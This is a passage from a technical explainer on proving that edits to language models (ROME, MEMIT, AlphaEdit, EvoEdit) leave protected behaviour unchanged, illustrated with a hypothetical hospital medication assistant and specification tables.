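# Certifying the safety of edited language models through formal guarantees on side effects

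## What a model edit changes, and what a certificate would say

Model editing changes a chosen part of a trained language model's behaviour without retraining the model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its weights, often billions of numbers arranged in matrices, store what it has learned. An editor alters these weights to correct a fact, remove a skill, or compress the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The edit can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change, which is called a side effect. A formal guarantee on side effects is a mathematical proof that a stated part of the model's behaviour stays within stated limits after the edit.

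Suppose a hospital runs a language model, the ward assistant, that answers nurses' questions about medication. New guidance lowers the maximum daily dose of one drug, and the supplier edits the model to give the new figure. The hospital now wants to know that the doses the model gives for other drugs have not changed. It could test everything again, but Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (*Provably Safe Model Updates*, 2025) point out that cost, delay or missing data often make full retesting impractical. A guarantee would let the hospital skip at least part of that work.

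### A layer that works as a memory

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part processes each token separately and holds about two-thirds of the weights, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

A feed-forward part receives a vector that describes one token in its context. A first matrix multiplies this vector, and a simple non-linear function (in the plainest case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) turns the result into a longer vector k. A second matrix W then produces the output v:

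W k = v

The layer adds v to a running description of the token, the residual stream, which all later layers read.

Geva and colleagues treated each entry of k as the strength of one stored memory. They sampled 160 memories from a 16-layer model with 4,096 per layer, and showed graduate students the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each one. The students found a recognisable pattern every time, such as phrases ending in a range of hours, or sentences about television series. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) takes a coarser view that suits editing better, treating the whole vector k as a key and the whole vector v as the value that W retrieves for it. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention.) When the ward assistant processes the name of a drug, a middle layer forms a key for that drug, and W returns a vector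 containing some of what the model has learned about it.

An edit of such a memory adds a matrix Δ, so that W becomes W + Δ. Write K₁ for the edit keys, stacked side by side as columns, and V₁ for the new values they should retrieve. Write K₀ for the protected keys, whose values V₀ = W K₀ should stay as they are. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, set out the editor's two wishes in this notation:

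(W + Δ) K₁ = V₁ and (W + Δ) K₀ = V₀

The second wish amounts to Δ K₀ = 0. A method named AlphaEdit tries to impose that condition directly; most others only approach it.

### The main kinds of edit

**Knowledge edits.** The method of Meng and colleagues, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, can make a model that places the Space Needle in Seattle place it in Paris. It first runs the model on the words "Space Needle" after various random openings and averages the keys that result. Next it searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally it solves for the Δ that links the key to that vector while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible. Only the second feed-forward matrix of one layer changes. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several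 layers, the third to the eighth in a model with six billion weights. In each layer it uses

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − W K₁

R is the correction still needed at the edit keys. C₀ is K₀K₀ᵀ multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the old associations count. Because C₀ is inside the inverse, Δ is small in directions that the old keys use heavily. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods optimize the same objective, except that ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly, while MEMIT fits it by least squares. Neither method requires the old facts to be preserved exactly. Both estimate the statistics of K₀ from a sample of text, because no one has a list of all the keys a model formed in training.

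**Skill removal and unlearning.** The editor wants the model to lose an ability, such as a dangerous one. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) defines two surgical edits for a network with one hidden layer. Ablation switches off chosen neurons by setting their rows of the first weight matrix and their bias terms to zero. A weight edit sets a single entry of the second matrix to zero, which cuts one neuron off from one output. In a transformer, the neurons behind a skill may work together with attention heads, in which case the editor must disable both. Certified unlearning is a separate line of work on whether the resulting model is statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the deleted data.

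**Steering** adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations, usually while the model runs. Uddin and colleagues fold that vector into the hidden layer's bias, so steering also becomes a weight change and the same proof method applies. Because a bias acts on every input, steering shifts the network's internal state even on questions unrelated to the edit's purpose.

In **fine-tuning**, the developer continues training the model on new examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write the result as θ′ = θ + u, where θ lists all the model's weights and u is the update. The update can change more than one matrix, although some variants train only a small set of weights and freeze the rest.

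**Pruning and quantization.** Pruning zeroes weights that seem unimportant, and quantization stores weights with fewer bits, so Δ is a rounding error spread through much of the model. Both are meant to make the model smaller or faster without changing its behaviour, so every change in behaviour is a side effect.

Other methods leave the original weights alone and attach an extra memory or a second model that takes over on selected inputs.

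### Why a small change spreads

ROME's formula shows the first route. Let k* be the edited key and v* its new value. For any other key k, the edit changes the layer's output by

(v* − W k*) · s(k), where s(k) = (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

and C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. At the edited key s equals 1 and the whole correction arrives. A key with s = 0 is safe. If the key of a second drug has s = 0.1, a tenth of the correction lands in the layer's output for that drug as well. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because inputs share weights: Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, and that the experts could name 3.6 patterns on average for each memory they examined.

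The second route runs through the rest of the network. Later layers read the residual stream, so a changed output in layer 5 changes the keys that form in layer 6. Meng and colleagues allow for this in MEMIT by editing the lowest layer first, then running the model again to collect fresh keys before they compute the change for the next layer. Attention also carries the altered description of one token to the tokens after it. If a nurse asks whether the corrected drug is safe alongside another one, the new value enters a calculation that the supplier may never have considered. Once the model has written one different word, that word becomes input for the words that follow.

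The side effects of edits also accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) repeatedly applied ROME and MEMIT to the same model and found that unedited facts began to change.

### Guarantee, certificate, certification

A guarantee is a proved statement together with its assumptions. For the ward assistant, the statement might be that the edited model gives the same dose as the unedited one for each of 200 listed drugs and every wording of the dose question within a described range. The specification defines precisely what must hold and on which inputs. Here it consists of the drug list, the range of wordings and the meaning of "same dose".

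A certificate records the guarantee with enough evidence for someone else to check it. Uddin and colleagues use a simple form of claim, that one output of the network stays above zero, or stays at or below zero, for every input in a box R. "Skill removed" means that the skill's output never rises above zero in its region; "skill preserved" is a pair of such claims about another output. To prove a claim, they use a solver to search R for an input that violates it. If the solver proves that no such input exists, that proof is the certificate.

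Certification is a decision by a responsible body that a system may be used for a stated purpose, and certificates are only part of what the body considers. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such work, describes certification more narrowly as an attestation that an object fulfils specified requirements, made by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. The standard calls a provider's own statement a "declaration". The ward assistant's supplier could therefore have a flawless proof and still have no certification. Papers on neural networks blur this distinction by using "certified" to mean "proved".

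### Sound, complete, worst case, average case

A program that checks claims about a network can return true, false or unknown. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call such a program sound if every claim it marks true is true, and complete if it marks every true claim as true. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Szász and colleagues observe that testing a network by searching for counterexamples, and approving it if none are found, is complete because it never rejects a true claim, but unsound because it approves false claims whose counterexamples it missed.

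For a safety decision, soundness matters more than completeness. The aviation software specialists Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, count an analysis as formal only if it is sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation, which for the exact solver of Uddin and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of branches inside the network. For their larger transformer they switched to bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits that are certain to enclose the true output. Limits that are too wide leave the checker in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state, so the ward assistant's edit may be harmless even if such a checker fails to approve it.

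Guarantees differ as well in how they treat the inputs. A worst-case guarantee covers every input x in a region R, so one bad answer anywhere in R would refute it. An average-case guarantee limits an expected value over some distribution P of inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use the form

E_P [ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ

where φ scores how badly the model with weights θ′ handles question x, whose right answer is y. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then δ = 0.001 allows the ward assistant one error in a thousand questions on average, and all the errors may concern the same drug. The worst-case guarantee rules that out inside R but does not cover a question outside it. One statement can also mix the two: the guarantee of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues holds for every update that the method lets through, however bad the new training data, yet only on average over questions.

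### Can the guarantee be had, and would it be enough?

For models of the size people use, the first half of the question is mostly about scale. The largest transformer on which Uddin and colleagues proved the effect of an edit has two layers and a width of 64, whereas MEMIT was already editing a model with 20 billion weights in 2022. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, met the same limit. Its *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports a successful demonstration on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, but identifies the tools' scalability as needing work. For a large model, a statement about one layer, such as Δ K₀ = 0, is far easier to obtain than one about the whole model, but the output the nurse reads depends on all the layers together.

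Some limits of a certificate would remain even with unlimited computing power. A guarantee about side effects does not show that the edit worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that a model had previously got wrong. The edited models answered 38.5% correctly on average, compared with roughly 96% in earlier reports. Many earlier tests had fed the model parts of the right answer while it was responding. The proof may also not apply to the model as it runs, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response, and these networks misled every verifier tested.

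The specification is another difficulty. A maximum dose is an easy case because anyone can look up the right number. Uddin and colleagues likewise chose skills that a short program can define, such as whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks, and they concede that real harms often have no such definition. Even a well-defined edit can miss its purpose. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a forum essay, describes a hypothetical edit that erases every fact about poisonous mushrooms from a chatbot that should not help people find them. The chatbot could still persuade someone that foraging is safe, or pick up the missing facts from a document that a user pastes in.

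Brown and colleagues raise a simpler problem from aviation. A proof can show that a system meets a requirement in every case, but it cannot show that the list of requirements is complete. The edit could provably leave all 200 adult doses on the hospital's list unchanged and still alter the ward assistant's advice on giving one of those drugs to a child, because no one had put children's doses on the list.

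## Stating what the edit must leave unchanged

A proof about an edited model covers only what the specification states, and specifications in research on editing are usually short. In the form that *HoReN* (2026) gives, each edit comes with a prompt x, a paraphrase of it, a new answer y* and one unrelated question u. The edited model f′ must satisfy

f′(x) = f′(paraphrase of x) = y* and f′(u) = f₀(u)

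where f₀ is the model before any editing. This protects a single unrelated answer per edit, which is far too little for a hospital.

The ward assistant, an invented system, answers 100 requests an hour, day and night, or 876,000 a year. The edit lowers one drug's maximum daily dose from 4 grams to 3, and the hospital also cares about the doses of 200 other drugs. A usable specification for this edit has five parts: the property, the reference, the inputs covered, the tolerance and the confidence.

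### The five parts

**The property** is what must be true of an answer. "The text is identical" is easy to check, but a model that rephrases its advice would fail. "The dose is the same" allows rephrasing, but the result can then depend on how much of the answer the check covers. Yang and colleagues found that some edited models gave the right answer and kept writing. One produced the expected "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". With Llama-3-8b, ROME succeeded on 95.4% of questions when the researchers judged only as many words as the expected answer had, but on 47.8% when they let the model finish. For the ward assistant, a safer property is that the answer states the right dose and no other.

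**The reference** is what the answer is compared with. It can be the old model's answer or an independent standard, such as the hospital's formulary (its approved list of drugs and doses). If the old model had one dose wrong, leaving that dose alone matches the old model but violates the formulary. A supplier who edits repeatedly must also specify which old model is the reference. *HoReN* always uses the original model. If each edit may instead change up to 0.1% of answers relative to the version just before it, then after 20 edits up to 2% of answers may differ from the original model's, even though every certificate was correct.

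**The inputs covered** can be a list, a distribution or a continuous region. A proof over a list of 20,000 questions covers only those questions. A claim about a distribution, such as the ward's ordinary traffic, only limits how often something goes wrong. A continuous region is possible because a language model turns each token into a vector before the first layer. The region might contain every input whose vectors lie within a distance ε of those for a listed question. No finite number of passed tests can prove a claim about every point in such a region. However, most of those points don't correspond to any text a person could type, and a nurse's rewording of a listed question may lie well outside the region.

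**The tolerance** is how much deviation the specification allows. One possible measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the old model's probabilities P(w) for each possible next token w with the new model's P*(w):

KL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P*(w) )

The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of at most 0.0002 means that no token's probability has moved by more than one percentage point. Still, if the ward assistant samples tokens according to their probabilities, the extra point could fall on a wrong digit in a dose. At worst, this would happen once in 100 requests, or once an hour.

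**The confidence level** applies when a bound is estimated from a random sample of requests, because the sample may be unrepresentative. At 99% confidence, the procedure gives a false bound at most one time in a hundred. A proof that covers every item on a list, or every point in a region, needs no confidence level because its conclusion follows from the assumptions.

### Where side effects turn up

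Measurements help to decide which inputs to cover. CounterFact, a common test set, contains 21,919 false statements for researchers to write into a model. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, a tester asks for Montesquieu's native language to see whether the model still answers French. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the edited statement in front of the same questions and counted how often GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, still rated the correct answer above the edit's new one.

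| GPT-J | Question alone | Edited statement placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Edited with ROME | 79% | 33% |
| Edited with MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| Edited by constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |

The added sentence misleads even the unedited model, so 63% is the fair baseline. ROME and MEMIT do badly against it, although both look almost harmless in the usual test. In one example, a smaller model was edited to place the Louvre in Rome, and merely mentioning the Louvre was then enough that it gave Rome as Obama's birthplace. A similar error could occur on a ward whenever a nurse asks about the corrected drug and then about another one.

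CounterFact also misses damage to other facts about the edited subject, because its questions concern different subjects. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial facts that linked 200 entities through 50 relations, so they knew every fact each model had learned. They then edited single facts with ROME. Facts with the same relation but a different subject survived in at least 99% of cases, while other facts about the edited subject survived in only 17% to 57%, depending on the model. ROME's formula makes this plausible, since other facts about the subject are likely to use a similar key.

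In the more realistic of their two sets of facts, where a few entities have many connections, edits to well-connected entities also did more damage (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.94). The experiments used GPT-2-type models and single-token names, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial model. The direction of the results probably does carry over, and it suggests that the facts most at risk are those about the corrected drug itself, such as its interactions, side effects and dose for children.

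Logical relations alone do not identify every fact that an edit puts at risk. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that an edit spreads between facts that the model stores in similar weights, even if they are logically unrelated or contradict each other. For unlearning, *RippleBench* (2025) measures the damage at increasing distances in meaning from the removed topic. The pattern of damage depended mainly on the unlearning method and much less on which of four model families was used. A supplier who changes the editing method should therefore also review the list of inputs that the edit must leave unchanged.

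### What happens after many edits

Early studies found that repeated editing degraded models. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied four methods to three models and tested eight abilities, including arithmetic, dialogue and summarization, and scores fell as edits accumulated. A single edit with one method, which alters individual neurons linked to a fact, brought LLaMA-1's scores close to zero on every task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, found that most methods left general ability intact for fewer than 20 edits. A few dozen edits lowered scores on the safety tests TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which concerns hateful statements. After 10,000 edits, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

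Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise under more realistic conditions, in which the models wrote freely and another language model judged their answers. A single edit had only minor effects on unrelated questions. After 1,000 successive edits, the average score on unrelated questions was 21.3%, and only about 10% of the edits still worked. One method, GRACE, scored 100% on the unrelated questions because it keeps its edits in a separate module. It would therefore have met a specification that covers only side effects, even though it gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

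Newer methods preserve general ability much better over many edits. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), models edited with older methods dropped to near-zero scores on standard language tasks within about 4,000 edits, while the new method kept most scores stable over 20,877. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) also reports a method that keeps ability close to the unedited model's over long sequences of edits, and the method in *BetaEdit* (2026) largely preserved scores on a broad knowledge test through 10,000. *UltraEdit* (2025) makes up to two million edits but does not evaluate the edited model at that scale. Collapse is therefore avoidable, at least for general ability. The specification should still state how many edits it covers, because a method that passes after one edit may fail after a thousand.

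### Finding changes that nobody listed

All these tests measure changes that someone anticipated. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes possible changes that no one anticipated. It gives the old and the new model the same prompts, grouped by topic. A language model reads pairs of answers from one group, typically 20, and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then receives the hypothesis and fresh answers, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other. The researchers accept a hypothesis if these scores separate the two models better than chance, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

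They tried this on Llama3-8B after ten ROME edits, a number that most methods in the study by Li and colleagues had tolerated. On average over three runs, 41 of 135 hypotheses passed for prompts about personality and values, 37 of 50 for prompts meant to bring out stereotypes, and 13 of 15 for questions about common misconceptions. The edited model often brought up Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and one of the facts written into it involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional yes-or-no test on the personality prompts had shown almost no change.

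The differences were modest. Given one answer from each model, the second language model's scores ranked the two correctly 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results also depend on the prompts. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the personality prompts produced no valid hypotheses, while the stereotype prompts produced ten. Because the system examines typical answers, it can miss rare failures. But it costs only about nine cents per hypothesis, so a supplier could afford to run it before deciding what to prove.

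### Some changes are wanted

If an edit lowers the maximum daily dose to 3 grams, the ward assistant should stop approving four 1-gram doses a day. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, and they built RippleEdits, a test set of 5,000 edits, to measure them. When an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also list Prince as the brother's sibling, and it should include the brother when asked about the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label. Prince's mother and his other siblings should stay the same. The three editing methods they tested often failed to produce the ripple effects, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

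Protecting old knowledge does not solve this. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, on 100 RippleEdits edits, AlphaEdit scored perfectly on keeping the other correct answers to the edited question, such as Prince's existing siblings, but scored 0.21 on logical consequences and zero on questions like the one about the record label. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average across five methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, and 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

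A careless list of protected inputs can make a proof guarantee an answer that the edit should have changed. If "May this patient have four 1-gram doses?" is on the list, the proof guarantees that the ward assistant still answers yes. The vocabulary adds to the risk, because *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" for an unwanted change that editors should eliminate completely. A specification therefore needs an explicit list of answers that must change. In medicine that list may be long, since a revised guideline or a newly discovered interaction often affects several facts at once (*MedREK*, 2025).

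Sometimes a new fact does not settle what else should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The hospital could face the same problem if its old advice limited patients with kidney disease to half the normal maximum and the new guidance does not mention them. Logic alone would not determine whether their limit is now 1.5 grams or still 2, so a pharmacist would have to decide before anyone could write the specification.

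### The old model's mistakes

The unedited model is a convenient reference because it has an answer to every question, but many of those answers are wrong. The three unedited models in the study by Yang and colleagues failed on between 10,213 and 12,715 of 19,249 questions, or 53% to 66%. If an edit were proved to change no answer on that set, more than half of the preserved answers would be wrong.

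An independent reference avoids this problem where one exists. The hospital has a formulary for doses, but nothing comparable for explaining a treatment to a worried relative. Huang and colleagues compromise by counting a change as damage only if the old answer was right and the new one is not. An edit can then correct old mistakes without penalty, but using this measure still requires knowing which old answers were right.

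### Harm has no simple test

A program can check a dose by finding the number and unit and comparing them with the formulary. It cannot decide this way whether an answer is harmful, because that often depends on facts outside the text. "Give two tablets" may be right for one patient and dangerous for another whose kidneys are failing. People also disagree. Hase and colleagues note that annotators judging whether one fact follows from another can split into two opposing groups, and that there is no agreed way to turn such judgments into a single label.

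Researchers measure a proxy for harm, which can mislead. In experiments by Li and colleagues, safety scores for many editing methods improved after 100 edits. The researchers suspect that the editing had badly disrupted the model's knowledge by then. If so, a proof about such a score would have certified a broken model as safer. Using a language model as the judge has a similar weakness, since the proof would be about the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

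Agreement with the old model is attractive partly because a program can check it without any definition of harm. Another option is a narrow rule that a program can apply, such as never stating a dose above the formulary's maximum. This catches one serious kind of error but misses harm by omission, for example when the ward assistant fails to mention a dangerous interaction. People have to read a sample of answers to look for harm that the rules miss.

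### The ward assistant's specification

The hospital's specification has five clauses, each with its own property, reference, inputs, tolerance and confidence.

| Clause | Property | Reference | Inputs covered | Tolerance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dose | States the new maximum and no other | New guidance | 25 listed wordings | No errors | Not needed |
| Consequences | Gives the answer that follows from the new maximum | Answers prepared by a pharmacist | 40 listed questions | No errors | Not needed |
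| Same drug | Names the correct interactions and warnings | Formulary | 300 listed questions | No errors | Not needed |
| Other doses | States the correct maximum and no other | Formulary | 20,000 listed questions, and all inputs within distance ε of them | No errors | Not needed |
| Other requests | Is not worse in a way that could change treatment | Original model's answer, compared by two pharmacists | Random requests from the ward's traffic | At most 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

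The 20,000 questions cover 200 drugs, for adults and for children, in 25 wordings. Each question is asked once alone and once after a question about the corrected drug. The answers are checked against the formulary, so a dose that the old model already had wrong makes the edited model fail until the supplier corrects that dose too.

A program can check the answers for the first four clauses, so those clauses might be provable. The fifth depends on pharmacists' judgment and can only be estimated from a sample. At 100 requests an hour, the fifth clause's tolerance allows an average of one worse answer every 100 hours, or about 88 a year.

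## Restricting the weight update to protect stored behaviour

The fourth clause of the hospital's specification protects the doses of other drugs. One way to meet it is to choose an editing method that cannot change them. Null-space projection changes a weight matrix only in directions that the protected keys do not use, so those keys should retrieve the same values as before. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies this technique to language models and presents a proof that the edited model's output stays unchanged on the protected knowledge. The algebra is correct, but it requires a matrix that is not possible in real models.

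### Deriving the update

MEMIT and similar methods look for the Δ that minimizes a sum of two errors:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the error on the protected ones. Minimizing the sum changes the protected values whenever this reduces the first error by more than it increases the second.

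AlphaEdit replaces the compromise with a constraint, in four steps.

1. Collect the protected keys. Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit uses a sample, with keys from 100,000 statements in Wikipedia. These form the columns of K₀.
2. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ. This matrix is much smaller than K₀ (6,400 rows and columns for GPT-2 XL), and it identifies the same unused directions. For any direction x, xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx equals ‖K₀ᵀx‖², which is zero only if every protected key is perpendicular to x.
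3. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the protected keys use that direction. Put the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero side by side in a matrix Û and set P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part that lies in unused directions and deletes the rest, so P K₀ = 0.
4. Allow only updates of the form ΔP.

For any Δ at all, it follows that

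(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀ + Δ (P K₀) = W K₀ = V₀

The second error term is now zero whatever the edit does, so the editor can drop it and minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

The last term, called a regularizer, keeps the update small. Fang and colleagues use λ = 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update in closed form, with R = V₁ − W K₁ as before and I the identity matrix:

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹

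P does not depend on the new facts, so the supplier computes it once and reuses it. For a series of edits, Fang and colleagues add a penalty ‖ΔPKₚ‖², where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The penalty reduces interference with those edits but does not rule it out, so the exact protection applies only to K₀.

### A layer with two weights

In a small example, a layer has keys with two entries, an output of one number, and weights W = (2, 2). The protected key (1, 0) retrieves 2. The edit key (1, 1) retrieves 4, which the edit should change to 3.

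The protected key uses only the first coordinate, so P deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second. With a negligible λ, the update is (0, −1) and the new weights are (2, 1). The protected key still retrieves 2, and the edit key retrieves 3. (With λ = 1 the update would be half as large and the edit key would retrieve 3.5.)

Now suppose that the key (1, 0.1) also deserved protection but was missing from K₀. The edit lowers its output from 2.2 to 2.1. This is a tenth of the change in the edit key's output, because the missing key's component in the only direction the edit may use is a tenth of the edit key's.

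Repeated edits make this worse. After ten edits that each lower the second weight by 1, the output for (1, 0.1) has fallen by 1, as much as a deliberate edit would have changed it. If the edits raised the weight as often as they lowered it, the errors would partly cancel, and a typical drift of 1 would take about 100 edits.

Adding the missing key to K₀ does not solve the problem, because the two protected keys then span the plane. The eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ are about 2.005 and 0.005. Since neither is zero, the exact P is the zero matrix and no edit is possible. Treating every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero makes the edit possible, but it moves each protected output by about 5% of the edit's change, one up and one down.

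### Why the exact guarantee fails in practice

Real layers behave like the second version of this example. Liu and colleagues point out that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so it has no zero eigenvalues and its true null space contains only the zero vector, as expected with 100,000 keys in 6,400 dimensions. A larger and more representative sample of protected keys makes an exact null space even less likely. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. They use a cutoff of 0.01, and Liu and colleagues use 0.02. With either cutoff, P K₀ is not zero and the equation above no longer holds.

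A weaker guarantee does survive. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, state it for a single edit: if ‖P K₀‖ ≤ ε, then

‖ΔP K₀‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ · ε

where ‖Δ‖ is the most by which Δ can stretch a vector. The square of ε is the sum of all the eigenvalues that the cutoff treated as zero, so a supplier can calculate it before making any edit. Over a series of edits the bounds add up, and nothing in the method keeps their sum small. Once an edit is finished, the supplier does not need the bound at all for keys it has on file. It can multiply the actual update by each of them and read off the change.

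Liu and colleagues measured ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, which they call "knowledge leakage", over 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout, with or without the penalty that protects earlier edits. It often exceeded MEMIT's because MEMIT's objective still penalizes changes to the protected values. AlphaEdit removed that term because an exact P would have made it unnecessary.

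### What happens to the edited models

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the method with the original code and then continued to 10,000 CounterFact edits, in batches of 100. They measured how often the model rated the new answer above the old one and how well it kept the right answers for neighbouring subjects.

| Edits | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, neighbouring facts | GPT-J, new facts | GPT-J, neighbouring facts |
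|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

The results after 2,000 edits match those in the original paper and already include a 20-point loss on neighbouring facts for Llama-3-8B. Each test compares two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. After 5,000 edits, both models were at chance on both new and old facts. Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether GPT-J's later recovery was real or came from the evaluation.

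Broader abilities also declined. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On XSTest, which checks that a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, the same model was stable until about 5,000 edits and then declined sharply. Edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores looked good. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the text-generation code, but fixing it did not fully restore the output, so the cause remains unclear.

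The method also failed to write new facts into two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in architecture are the cause. For example, Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward output after the edited matrix, and the calculation of the new values does not account for this rescaling.

Liu and colleagues report an even steeper decline, with AlphaEdit scoring 0% on new facts after 5,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. They edited one fact at a time and counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked it above every alternative, which is much stricter than comparing two answers. Both studies found that AlphaEdit's performance had declined after 5,000 edits to this model.

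### How much of the protection comes from the projection

AlphaEdit outperformed older methods over the first few thousand edits. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FisherEdit* that this advantage comes mostly from the regularizer. They examined the projection matrix P for Llama-3-8B at the default cutoff and found it close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. P blocked only the few dozen directions with eigenvalues above the cutoff and left thousands open to the edit.

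A few dozen directions could still be the ones that matter most, so Yang, Fu and colleagues switched the projection off and kept everything else the same. The scores for new facts, paraphrases and neighbouring facts barely changed over most of the range of λ they tried. With the projection on and λ = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and the scores collapsed. From λ = 0.001 upwards the updates stayed bounded and the exact value mattered little. On Llama-3-8B, the average score changed by only 0.8 points between λ = 1 and λ = 0.001. The regularizer seems to help mainly by keeping the updates from growing out of control.

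*FedAlphaEdit* bounds leakage by the size of the update times ε, which helps to explain these findings. The regularizer reduces the size of the update, while a projection close to the identity does little to reduce ε. A small update may be good engineering, but it would not satisfy the hospital's specification, which requires the much stronger guarantee that the protected values did not change.

A stricter cutoff makes the projection block more directions. When Yang, Fu and colleagues tried this, the edits preserved neighbouring facts better but succeeded much less often, because the blocked directions also contained information needed for the new facts. In the two-weight layer, the same conflict appears once both protected keys are in K₀.

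### EvoEdit: updating the projection after each edit

AlphaEdit computes P once, so P takes no account of facts written later. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, shrink P after every edit so that the next one also avoids the keys just used:

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ − QQᵀ

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part of the new keys that Pₜ₋₁ did not block. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if the first P is exact and no small singular values are discarded, Pₜ blocks exactly the directions that the original protected keys and all edits so far have used.

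In practice they do discard small singular values, and for this case they give an interference bound. If P̃ is the projection the computer actually uses and P* the ideal one, then a later edit Δ of size at most Γ changes the layer's output for a key x by at most

Γ · ‖P̃ − P*‖ · ‖x‖

This follows directly from P*x = 0. The difficulty is in knowing ‖P̃ − P*‖, and the assumptions needed there are demanding:

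- The first projection must be exact. The formula in the proof requires the protected keys to be linearly independent, which is impossible for 100,000 keys in a space with fewer dimensions.
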